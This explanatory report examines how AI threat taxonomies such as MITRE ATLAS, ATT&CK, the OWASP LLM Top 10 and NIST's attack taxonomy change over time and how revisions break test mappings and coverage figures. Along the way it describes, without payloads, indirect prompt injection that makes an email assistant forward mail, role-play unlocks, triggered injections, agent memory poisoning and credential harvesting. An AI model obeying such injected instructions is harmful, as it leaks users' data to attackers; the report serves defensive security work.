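# Keeping AI Threat Taxonomies and Coverage Maps Current

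## What threat taxonomies and coverage maps are, and how they go out of date

A threat taxonomy is an organised set of named categories for the ways people can attack or misuse a system, or the ways the system can fail. Security teams use taxonomies to decide what to defend against and to describe incidents in the same terms as other teams. Taxonomies for AI systems are new and change often, because researchers and attackers keep finding new attacks. After each change, anyone who has mapped tests, detection rules or legal duties to the old categories has to check whether those mappings are still correct.

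### One attack in three taxonomies

The main taxonomies all include indirect prompt injection, but each classifies it differently. A large language model (LLM) receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, document or email for the model to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built into an email program that follows such an instruction and forwards the user's mail to the attacker. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, and the victim is often the person using it.

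MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and ways of reaching them (techniques). The non-profit MITRE, Microsoft and others launched it in 2020. Security teams use it to think through possible attacks on their own systems, as Thoughtworks (2026) recommends. ATLAS lists indirect prompt injection as AML.T0051.001, "Indirect", a sub-technique (a more specific version) of "LLM Prompt Injection". MITRE's *Indirect* defines it by how the malicious prompt reaches the model, which is through a separate data channel.

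The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. The list's main users are developers, data scientists and security staff. Its first item, LLM01 "Prompt Injection", covers both direct injection, which the user types, and indirect injection, which has no category of its own.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt injection can make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or leak private data, so it appears under three headings with the same code, NISTAML.015.

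A fourth resource, the MIT AI Risk Repository, has a wider scope, covering risks well beyond security. Its staff collect risks from other people's frameworks into a database for researchers, policymakers and practitioners. Its *Repository Update* (2025) put the total at more than 1,700 coded risks.

### Entries, mappings and coverage maps

Each category in a taxonomy is an entry with a name, a definition and usually an identifier, a code that outsiders use to cite it. NIST added an index of identifiers to its report only in 2025. In slides on that edition, Vassilev explained that the index lets people refer precisely to single attacks and helps companies build products that check compliance.

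A mapping is a recorded link from an outside item, such as a test, a law or an incident, to an entry in a taxonomy. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) gives an example from a catalogue of safety controls, in which CONTROL-037, "implement AI alignment validation system", is linked to the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Often nobody records these links. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, has fields for several taxonomies, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that these fields are empty in most reports.

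A crosswalk is a table of mappings between two taxonomies, or between two versions of one taxonomy. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts known attacks into eleven types and lists the counterparts of each in the NIST report and in ATLAS. Its "prompt injection" type corresponds to six NIST entries and four ATLAS entries. Its "adversarial fine-tuning" type, which means further training a model for a harmful purpose, has no counterpart listed in either.

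A coverage map shows which entries in a taxonomy have at least one defence, test or rule mapped to them. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on a guardrail (a filter that screens what goes into and comes out of a model), compares the guardrail's risk categories with three OWASP lists. The categories cover 8 of 10 entries on the LLM list, 8 of 17 on a list of threats to AI agents and 6 of 10 on a shorter list for agents, so the product's coverage is 80, 47 or 60 per cent depending on the list. Coverage maps can also show how well laws and standards address each risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents from 1 (no mention) to 3 (good coverage) on each of the MIT repository's 24 risk subdomains.

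Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads email and handles files, and uses eight tests to check it against a threat taxonomy with five entries.

| Entry | Definition | Tests mapped to it |
|---|---|---|
| E1 Direct prompt injection | The user types instructions that override the developer's | 1: a plain order to ignore the rules; 2: a role-play that unlocks forbidden answers |
| E2 Indirect prompt injection | Material that the model reads contains hidden instructions | 3: a web page; 4: an email; 5: a document whose instruction takes effect only when the user later types a certain word |
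| E3 Data poisoning | The attacker plants harmful examples in the training data | 6: a tampered training set |
| E4 Plugin misuse | The attacker gets the model to misuse a connected plugin | 7: sending a file to a stranger; 8: deleting a calendar |
| E5 Model theft | The attacker copies the model by sending it many queries | None |

Four of the five entries have a test, so the company reports coverage of 80 per cent.

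### What a revision does to the map

Curators can change a taxonomy in seven basic ways. Each row below applies one of these changes to the original map, while the company keeps running the same eight tests.

| Change | In the example | Effect on the mappings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | E6 "Memory poisoning" joins the list | All stay true, but no test points to E6 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Rename | E4 becomes "Tool misuse" | Links by code survive and links by name break | 4 of 5 (80%) |
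| Redefine | E4 narrows to plugins that send data out | Test 8 no longer fits, although its code still works | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Move | E2 becomes E1.1, a sub-entry of E1 | Tests 3 to 5 cite a dead code until someone redirects them | 3 of 5 (60%), then 4 of 5 |
| Split | E2 divides into E2a (acts at once) and E2b (waits for a trigger) | Someone must reread tests 3 to 5 and assign each one | 5 of 6 (83%) |
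| Merge | E1 and E2 become "Prompt injection" | Tests 1 to 5 carry over, and the map loses the difference between them | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Withdraw | E5 disappears | None changes | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The assistant is equally safe in every row, yet its coverage ranges from 60 to 100 per cent. Redefinition is the hardest change to notice because it leaves no broken link and does not change the total. A merge also hides differences in testing. Once E1 and E2 are one entry, a company that ran only test 1 would get the same tick as a company that ran all five. If the curators withdrew E3 instead of E5, test 6 would no longer match any entry, though the attack it imitates would be as real as before.

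There are close real-world examples of all these changes. In September 2025, ATLAS renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and added "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered" as a sub-technique, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). This addition may work like a split, because some tests that people had mapped to "Indirect" could now fit the new entry better. OWASP dropped its entry for model theft in 2025, and in 2026 it renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" and widened its scope, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

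ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, had a larger reorganisation in April 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month show the tactic "Defense Evasion" splitting into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Nine techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers industrial equipment moved down a level, so "Default Credentials" became "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials". MITRE calls an old entry revoked when another entry replaces it, and deprecated when nothing does. A deprecation can be temporary. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared nine versions earlier. A team that had deleted its mappings to that technique would have to remake them.

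### Three ways of being out of date

A taxonomy can omit a known attack. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools), includes the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after it has won the user's trust. This attack overlaps with several entries on OWASP's list for AI agents but matches none of them precisely, so the list covers it only partly. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) finds a wider gap in the MIT repository, which has no main category for identity governance, the control of which accounts and software agents may do what. Both papers propose their own taxonomies, which are easier to justify if existing ones have gaps. Some gaps are deliberate, since a list of ten risks has to leave things out.

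Other taxonomies keep entries that no longer fit. The old ATLAS name "LLM Plugin Compromise" tied an attack to plugins, which are only one way of giving a model access to other software. A tester who took the name literally could find no plugins in an AI agent and mark the entry irrelevant, even though the agent's other tools were open to the same abuse.

Mappings can also be stale when the taxonomy itself is current. OWASP published a new edition of its LLM list in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). A month later, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reported that its staged attacks represented 11 of 25 OWASP categories and partly covered three more. Ten of those 25 categories came from the 2025 edition of the LLM list. The paper's table names that edition, so it is accurate for the 2025 list, but readers can't assume its codes mean the same thing in the new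 one. LLM06 meant excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) in 2025, while the sixth entry in 2026 is unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources.

Curators can fix a missing or ill-fitting entry themselves, but they usually cannot fix stale mappings, which are in other people's test suites, products and papers. Fixing the taxonomy also makes more mappings stale, because almost every change that closes a gap or corrects a definition means someone else has to check a mapping.

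### Why completeness and stability pull apart

The conflict is already present in the standard account of what a taxonomy should be. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy T as a set of n dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

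Here Dᵢ is a dimension, such as the source of a malicious instruction, and the Cᵢⱼ are its characteristics, such as "the user" and "outside material". The characteristics in each dimension must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one. Nickerson and colleagues add that a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible when new kinds of object appear, and explanatory.

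Threat taxonomies in use often break the rule that categories shouldn't overlap. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST gives model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) three identifiers, and that NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.027 describe identical attacks from different angles. This makes counting unreliable, because a single test can count towards several entries. NIST's choice is defensible, though, because some attacks do serve several goals, and a scheme that forced each one under a single goal would misdescribe them.

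Exhaustiveness causes more trouble over time. Suppose a taxonomy covers every attack known this year, and next year someone finds one that fits no entry. If the curators leave it out, the taxonomy is no longer exhaustive. Putting it under "other" keeps the taxonomy formally exhaustive, but nobody can tell which attack a test mapped to "other" covers. If they add an entry that overlaps with no existing one, existing mappings stay valid. If the new entry does overlap, as one for triggered injections would with E2, the curators must also narrow the older entry to keep the two exclusive, and some mappings to it become false. Keeping a taxonomy exhaustive and exclusive as its subject grows will therefore repeatedly disrupt work that others have based on it.

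Nickerson and colleagues give a rule for when to stop building a taxonomy. Among other things, the last round of work must have added, merged or split nothing, and every characteristic must apply to at least one real object. Research on attacks against machine learning moves so quickly that a taxonomy that meets the first condition will soon need changes again. Vassilev's slides cite a search that found more than 11,354 preprints on such attacks between 2021 and July 2024. The second condition also prevents curators from including categories for attacks that nobody has yet seen. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that about two-thirds of the taxonomies published in information systems since 2013 follow the method, but they also cite a complaint that its stopping rules are "often difficult to apply in practice".

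Some delay is unavoidable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that ATT&CK and ATLAS are backward-looking and organised around observed behaviour. This slightly overstates the case for ATLAS, which also accepts techniques that have worked only in a research setting, but even those must be demonstrated before they can be added.

A taxonomy stays current longer if it classifies by something that changes slowly. When Nickerson and colleagues built a taxonomy of mobile applications, they sorted them by how people interact with them and ignored the devices, because a scheme based on the technology would soon have gone out of date. For AI threats, the attacker's goals are probably a similarly stable basis, since leaking private data will remain a goal long after today's methods have gone. However, categories based on goals are less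 specific, so a heading like "privacy" gives a tester much less guidance than "instructions hidden in an email".

There are four main views on how to manage this conflict. MITRE keeps a registry of permanent entries, in which a standing team gives each entry a lasting identifier and publishes every change. OWASP and NIST prefer dated editions, each a complete list that replaces the last, so that a citation stays correct for its year. The MIT AI Risk Repository works like a living systematic review, which researchers update by a fixed search method as new studies appear. Supporters of linked ontologies expect no single list to become the standard, so they write machine-readable statements of how the entries in many taxonomies relate to one another.

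## Permanent entries kept by a standing team: the MITRE registries

MITRE runs ATT&CK and ATLAS as registries, in which identifiers are permanent, the curators publish every change, and a paid team is responsible for consistency. Each practice prevents a problem for users of the taxonomy, such as a company that has mapped 500 detection rules to its entries. If the curators quietly dropped or reused codes the company had cited, the company wouldn't know that its map was now wrong. If they rewrote definitions without publishing the changes, the company would have to reread the whole taxonomy to find out which rules to check. And if nobody were responsible for the taxonomy as a whole, two contributors could add the same attack under different names.

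Outsiders can automate their use of a taxonomy that works like this. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes software that assesses an AI system with rules generated from ATLAS. Handwritten rules would be hard to maintain, because one update to ATLAS could mean editing many rules that depend on each other. The software starts from a table of links:

R ⊆ T × M

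Here T is the set of attack techniques and M is the set of mitigations (defensive measures). A pair (t, m) is in R when ATLAS lists mitigation m for technique t. The framework divides each technique's mitigations into core and optional ones. A compiler turns this division into rules that take evidence s about a system and return the attack's feasibility level, Fₜ(s). A separate calculation gives the attack's impact, Iₜ, so the result for each technique is the pair (Fₜ(s), Iₜ). When MITRE publishes a new version of ATLAS, the user recompiles the rules from the new data.

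Recompiling removes the clerical work of an update, but people still have to make some judgements. ATLAS describes mitigations in general terms, so someone must specify what counts as evidence that a company has put each one in place. Someone must also decide whether a newly added mitigation is core or optional.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) looked for ATLAS counterparts to 333 ATT&CK techniques. MITRE had published explicit cross-references for only 33 of them. The study matched the other 300 at the level of tactics, by similarity of meaning. It labelled those matches as its own inferences, and another team could reasonably match the techniques differently.

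### How ATT&CK records a change

Each ATT&CK technique has a stable identifier, a description, and links to the associated attackers, software, mitigations and detections, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026). The identifier is a T followed by four digits, and a sub-technique adds three more. For example, MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* lists T1098.007 as a new sub-technique of T1098, "Account Manipulation". A sub-technique's code includes its parent's number, so one that moves to another parent needs a new code. The old code stays on record permanently, so anyone who looks it up can find out what happened to it.

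ATT&CK has four kinds of version number. MITRE's *Version History* explains the numbering of the whole catalogue, and its *Versioning Philosophy* explains the other three. One of those three belongs to STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, which the standards organisation OASIS maintains.

| What the number describes | Example | Who sets it | What a change means |
|---|---|---|---|
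| The whole catalogue | v20.1 | MITRE | First digit group: a regular release with new content. Second: small corrections |
| One entry | 1.2 | ATT&CK's curators | First digit: a substantial change that may affect how people interpret the entry. Second: a clarification or small addition |
| ATT&CK's data format | 3.3.0 | ATT&CK's team | First digit: older software may stop working. Second: new features. Third: fixes |
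| The STIX standard | 2.1 | OASIS | Every program that reads STIX may need an update |

The format and the content have separate version numbers because they change at different speeds and affect different people. A security analyst needs to know whether the meaning of a technique has changed, and a programmer needs to know whether software can still read the file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre MITRE runs with member companies, compared two releases in which the record of one malware campaign went from version 1.0 to 1.1 and its format went from 3.2.0 to 3.3.0. The small change to the content version suggests that an analyst could keep earlier conclusions about the campaign. A programmer would have more to check, because format 3.3.0 introduced a new way of recording how to detect a technique.

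In that format, MITRE also warns people before making changes that could break existing software. It has deprecated the older links between techniques and detection data, but programmers can keep using them until format 4.0.0, when MITRE plans to remove them. *ATT&CK Versioning* lists which ATT&CK releases each version of MITRE's software library supports. Version 4 officially supports ATT&CK v15 to v18 and may miss or misread data in a newer release.

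The version number on each entry helps people notice redefinitions. A company can store the version it read next to each mapping. After a release, a short program compares the stored numbers with the current ones and lists the entries that differ. MITRE gives sample code for this. If an entry has gone from 1.3 to 2.0, someone should reread every mapping to it. If it has gone from 1.3 to 1.4, the mappings are probably still right, though this depends on the curators having correctly judged the change to be minor. The system adds complexity, and MITRE acknowledges that it often confuses people who expect a single sequence of versions.

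MITRE can withdraw an entry by revoking, deprecating or deleting it. A revoked entry has a "revoked-by" link to its replacement. If MITRE has since revoked the replacement too, a program checking a company's map can keep following these links until it reaches an active entry. A deprecated entry has no such link, so the program must refer it to a person. Since July 2020, the first paragraph of a deprecated entry should in most cases give the reason for its withdrawal, according to MITRE's *Archived changelog*. A deleted entry disappears from the data altogether, so a program has no link to follow.

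A revoked-by link points to the entry that replaced the old one, but doesn't guarantee that the two mean the same thing. This matters most when MITRE reorganises many entries at once, as it did in 2018, 2020 and 2026.

### Two releases a year, with changelogs

MITRE has published a major version of ATT&CK every April and October since October 2020. The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026, followed by a small correction, v20.1. According to MITRE, the part of v20 that covers ordinary company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The part for mobile phones has 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques, and the part for industrial equipment has 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques. ATT&CK grows slowly. The April release had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for company networks, so MITRE added nine entries to about 700 in six months.

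Every release has one changelog for people and another in JSON for programs. Both group changed objects by type of change, from new entries and major revisions down to corrected typing errors. In v20, MITRE made minor changes and no major ones to 13 of the 106 "data components" for company networks, the kinds of log record that detection rules can use, so a team that trusts the numbering can leave its rules unchanged. For releases such as v16.0, MITRE also offered files that colour the changed techniques on its standard ATT&CK chart.

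In v20, MITRE restored the mobile technique "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", which had been out of use for four years, since v12 replaced v11 in October 2022. A company that had marked its mappings as inactive instead of deleting them could reactivate them and check them against the current text. MITRE doesn't count a restored entry as new, so the changelog has no heading for new mobile techniques, and a team that looked only for new entries would miss the change.

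### ATLAS, from 30 techniques to monthly releases

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart of attacks on machine-learning systems in the style of ATT&CK. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) records the launch of the ATLAS website with 30 techniques and 13 case studies of attacks. MITRE imported 14 of the 16 tactics, and several techniques, from v9 of ATT&CK, so security teams could read the new chart without learning new terms for an attacker's goals. But a copied tactic can become outdated when MITRE changes the original. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists two more case studies and no new techniques.

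The number of techniques had more than doubled by September 2025, when MITRE released v5.0.0. Later counts come from other organisations. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for v5.1.0, and *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial reference page, gives the same number for v5.4.0. One of these figures is probably wrong, because v5.4.0 added new techniques. The reference page also warns that its counts come mainly from Vectra AI. The highest count is in ThreatConnect's *CAL Release Notes*, which describe updating a threat-intelligence product to ATLAS v5.5.0.

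| ATLAS version | Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 | 17 | MITRE |
| v2.2.0 | October 2021 | 30 | 17 | MITRE |
| v5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 | 46 | MITRE |
| v5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 | not given | Vectra AI |
| v5.4.0 | February 2026 | 84 | 56 | *MITRE ATLAS* |
| v5.5.0 | 2026 | 97 | 58 | ThreatConnect |

If ThreatConnect's figures are right, ATLAS had 112 entries in September 2025 and has since gained 43. ATT&CK has been larger than ATLAS throughout the period covered here, and its recent releases have each added only about one per cent. Mappings to ATLAS therefore need more frequent attention than mappings to ATT&CK, even though most changes are additions, which leave existing mappings true.

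MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. It lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) announced that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases to get updates to defenders faster. It also described new ways for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies through the website.

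With a monthly schedule, accepted entries are published sooner, but everyone who depends on ATLAS has twelve releases a year to check instead of about four. This is a small burden for a company with software that compares versions or recompiles rules, but it may be too much for one that keeps its map in a spreadsheet. Such a company could sensibly pick one release a year and state which one it used. MITRE makes this possible by putting all of ATLAS in one data file with a version number. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed 29 tagged versions of that data as of April 2026.

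### How much evidence an entry needs

The two registries have different rules for admitting an attack. ATT&CK describes what attackers have been seen to do, and MITRE (2026) calls it "grounded in real-world observations" in its announcement of an advisory council for the catalogue. ATLAS also accepts attacks that have worked only in research. Since September 2025 its data have included a field called "technique maturity", and MITRE defines three levels:

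- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant forward private files. The technique is feasible if a university group gets it to work on a model in its laboratory, demonstrated if testers hired by a bank get it to work on a realistic copy of the bank's assistant, and realized once a criminal successfully uses it against a real bank. The entry's code and definition can stay the same as the evidence improves, so nobody has to remake a mapping.

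The levels rank attacks by evidence of use, which is little guide to how dangerous they are. A feasible attack might do far more harm the first time anyone tries it than a realized one does. Still, a team with a week to spare can now filter the ATLAS chart and start with attacks that criminals already use, while a developer planning next year's product can look at the rest.

Prompt injection shows how much the two rules can differ in practice. ATLAS already had an entry for it in September 2025, when MITRE added the "triggered" variant. MITRE added it to ATT&CK only in v20, thirteen months later. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks "Indirect Prompt Injection" (T1698) and "Direct Prompt Injection" (T1699) as new in that release. They are separate techniques in ATT&CK but sub-techniques of a single entry in ATLAS. The same attack therefore has different codes at different levels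 in MITRE's two registries, and a company that uses both needs a crosswalk between them.

### New entries for AI agents

Most of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Fourteen of the fifteen additions in v5.0.0 came from work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already published an open-source chart of attacks on agents, and it worked with MITRE to adapt entries from that chart for ATLAS. MITRE's changelog dates the release to September 2025, while Vectra AI dates the Zenity update to October.

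Seven of Zenity's fourteen entries are techniques and seven are sub-techniques. They cover things that an agent has and a plain chatbot may lack:

| What the attacker exploits | Entries in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| What the agent remembers | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with sub-techniques for long-term memory and for a single conversation thread |
| How someone has set the agent up | Modify AI Agent Configuration; Discover AI Agent Configuration, with sub-techniques for its knowledge sources, tools and activation triggers |
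| Passwords and keys within its reach | RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Data and tools within its reach | Data from AI Services, with sub-techniques for RAG databases and agent tools; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model searches a store of documents before it answers. Before v5.0.0, a tester who found that a planted sentence stayed in an agent's memory and changed its behaviour weeks later could have filed this under prompt injection. The new entry records that the effect lasts after the conversation ends.

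The contribution has a conflict of interest, because a company that sells protection for agents benefits when a respected registry lists more attacks on agents. But such companies are also among the first to see these attacks, and MITRE's staff worked with Zenity on the entries before publishing them. A standing team helps because someone without a product to sell can turn down or reword a proposal.

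In February 2026 MITRE tried a faster procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. After a series of security incidents, MITRE's researchers mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and drew the sequence of steps in each attack (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). They then looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the steps attackers rely on, because blocking one can stop several attacks. Sundar reports that the investigation identified seven new techniques and led to a case study of OpenClaw control panels that were exposed to outsiders.

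Cunningham and Dotter later wrote that the project had produced the first "ATLAS Rapid Response Report", which appears to be this investigation. A report like this can warn defenders about an attack while curators are still deciding how to word a permanent entry, so they have less need to rush the entry. The report also gives them a description of real incidents to work from.

### Gaps from waiting for real attacks

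Critics of ATT&CK's rule can point out that defenders need to prepare for attacks before criminals use them. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications in its 2026 list, even though there had been few incidents. A company that relied only on ATT&CK would have had no entry for prompt injection until two months after that list came out.

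Observed attacks are also a biased sample, because attacks that are hard to detect are less likely to appear in incident reports. A Graph-Based Approach notes that existing detection rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK's techniques, and that tools based on those rules can't identify techniques nobody has modelled yet. If a registry accepts only observed attacks, the entries defenders need most may be the last ones added.

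The reply is that ATT&CK does a different job. Its entries link to real attackers, the software they used and the traces they left. Detection engineers rely on these details, which don't exist for an attack that nobody has carried out. ATT&CK does include attacks once they occur. Version 20 added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems, as well as new techniques focused on AI. MITRE can also leave early warnings to ATLAS. This reply is sound for companies that follow both registries, but weak for the many that built their programmes around ATT&CK before AI systems mattered to them.

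Some gaps would remain even if MITRE admitted every attack immediately, because a list of separate techniques doesn't record well how an attacker combines them. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) compares the ATT&CK techniques used by 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misusing its models in cyberattacks. One espionage campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, yet its operators used about as many techniques as medium-risk users did. It stood out because they had an AI agent chain the stages of the attack together. The campaign had been observed and its steps had entries, so the gap didn't come from waiting for evidence.

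### Clutter from admitting attacks early

The opposite worry is that ATLAS accepts too much. Researchers publish attacks that work on one model in one laboratory and never appear again. Curators who replace a list every year can drop a mistaken entry from the next edition, but MITRE has to deprecate or revoke the entry and keep the record, because people may already have cited its code in tests and products. Each weak entry also takes up the time of everyone who tries to cover the whole list. Monthly releases could make this worse by leaving curators less time to compare proposals with existing entries.

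MITRE uses the maturity label to answer the complaint that ATLAS presents laboratory results as established threats. The label lets readers treat feasible attacks differently from realized ones, and a team that wants only proven attacks can filter out the rest. It also preserves useful knowledge about research that might otherwise stay scattered across papers until someone misuses it.

It doesn't deal with entries that overlap. Suppose a tester gets an agent to retrieve a password from a RAG database. The result fits both "RAG Credential Harvesting" and "Data from AI Services: RAG Databases". MITRE added both entries in the same release. As with NIST's overlapping codes, it makes sense to keep them separate because stealing credentials and collecting data are different goals, but one test can count towards both.

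*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, compares its own scheme with ATLAS, and the comparison suggests how mixed the ATLAS entries have become. The survey finds a counterpart for "delay execution of LLM instructions" (AML.T0094). It leaves out the direct, indirect and triggered forms of prompt injection because they describe how an attack is delivered, "LLM trusted output components manipulation" because it describes the attacker's goal, and tool poisoning (AML.T0110) partly because it concerns a stage in the attack's life cycle. The survey has a narrower purpose than ATLAS, so these omissions aren't errors in either one. But when some entries describe a route and others a goal, one attack will often match several.

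On balance, ATLAS's rule suits AI systems better than ATT&CK's would. Researchers have often described attacks on AI models well before criminals used them, and a developer can change a design more cheaply before release than after an incident. More cautious users can use the maturity labels to keep something close to ATT&CK's standard. The check for overlap is the weaker part of the arrangement, because no label can replace it and MITRE's curators now have to make it every month.

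## Dated editions: the OWASP Top 10 and the NIST attack taxonomy

OWASP and NIST hold their changes until the next edition. Companies that follow ATLAS now have a release to check every month, but OWASP published no new edition of its LLM list between November 2024 and August 2026.

The fixed text of a dated edition is a great advantage in contracts. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot in January 2025, and the contract requires the supplier to test it every year against the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list. Two years later, both sides can open the same document and see what the supplier owed. If the contract had named a catalogue that changes every month, the supplier's duties could have changed every month without its consent. Naming one release of that catalogue would prevent this, but that release would then be serving as a dated edition. Auditors benefit too, because they can compare two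 suppliers only if both tested against the same list.

Short, fixed lists are also easier to teach. A trainer can prepare a course once and give it for a year, and developers can remember ten headings but not the 150 or so entries in ATLAS. O'Reilly's *Chapter 2. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, from a book by the LLM list's founder, Steve Wilson, recounts that Jeff Williams wrote the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001 as an accessible guide for web developers, most of whom knew little about security at the time.

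Replacing the whole list also lets OWASP's editors fix its structure. They can merge, rename and reorder risks, and new readers don't have to learn the list's history.

### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP released version 1.0 of the LLM list in August 2023 to educate developers, designers, managers and others about the risks (Paganini, 2023, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*). Version 1.1 followed within about two months. *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (OWASP, 2023) describes clearer definitions and 35 suggestions from the community. The second edition has "2025" in its title but came out in November 2024. OWASP dates the third to 3 August 2026.

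The table shows what each code has meant. The 2025 and 2026 columns follow Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing.

| Code | 2023 (v1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
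| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
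| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Eight of the ten OWASP codes changed meaning between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and only LLM01 has kept its meaning in every edition. All ten subjects survived, one of them under a new name. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls the new edition "more evolution than revolution", which is true of the risks but not of the codes. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so reordering the risks changes their codes. MITRE avoids this problem because the numbers in its codes, such as T1098, don't depend on how serious the technique is.

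A crosswalk from the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition needs only ten rows because each entry has one successor. Mapping the 2023 edition to the 2025 edition was harder. Model theft became part of unbounded consumption, and the guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* traces insecure plugin design to two later entries, excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where the tool came from). Anyone with tests mapped to the old plugin entry had to reread each test to decide where it belonged.

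Even when the crosswalk lists only one successor for a category, following it can overstate coverage. A company may have tested whether its chatbot reveals its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and mapped that test to LLM07:2025. The crosswalk maps this category to LLM08:2026, "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers leaks of retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the chatbot's tools. The company's new map would then mark those leaks as covered, although the company has never tested for them.

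### Three meanings of LLM06

Suppose a bank wants to test an assistant that reads customers' email. Under the 2023 meaning of LLM06, sensitive information disclosure, a tester asks the assistant for another customer's address. Under the 2025 meaning, excessive agency, the tester checks whether an assistant that only needs to read email can also send it. Under the 2026 meaning, unbounded consumption, the tester sends short requests that make the model do long and expensive work. The assistant could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, but the bank might record "LLM06: passed" whichever test it used.

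The first two risks lost the code because they rose in the ranking. Sensitive information disclosure moved from sixth to second in the 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* quotes Wilson explaining that models had repeatedly exposed private data. Excessive agency then moved from sixth to third in 2026.

OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* added a year suffix to each code. "LLM06:2025" will always mean excessive agency, whatever later editions contain. The codes in the 2023–24 list have no suffix, so a bare "LLM06" could be a correct code from that list or a newer one from which someone has dropped the year.

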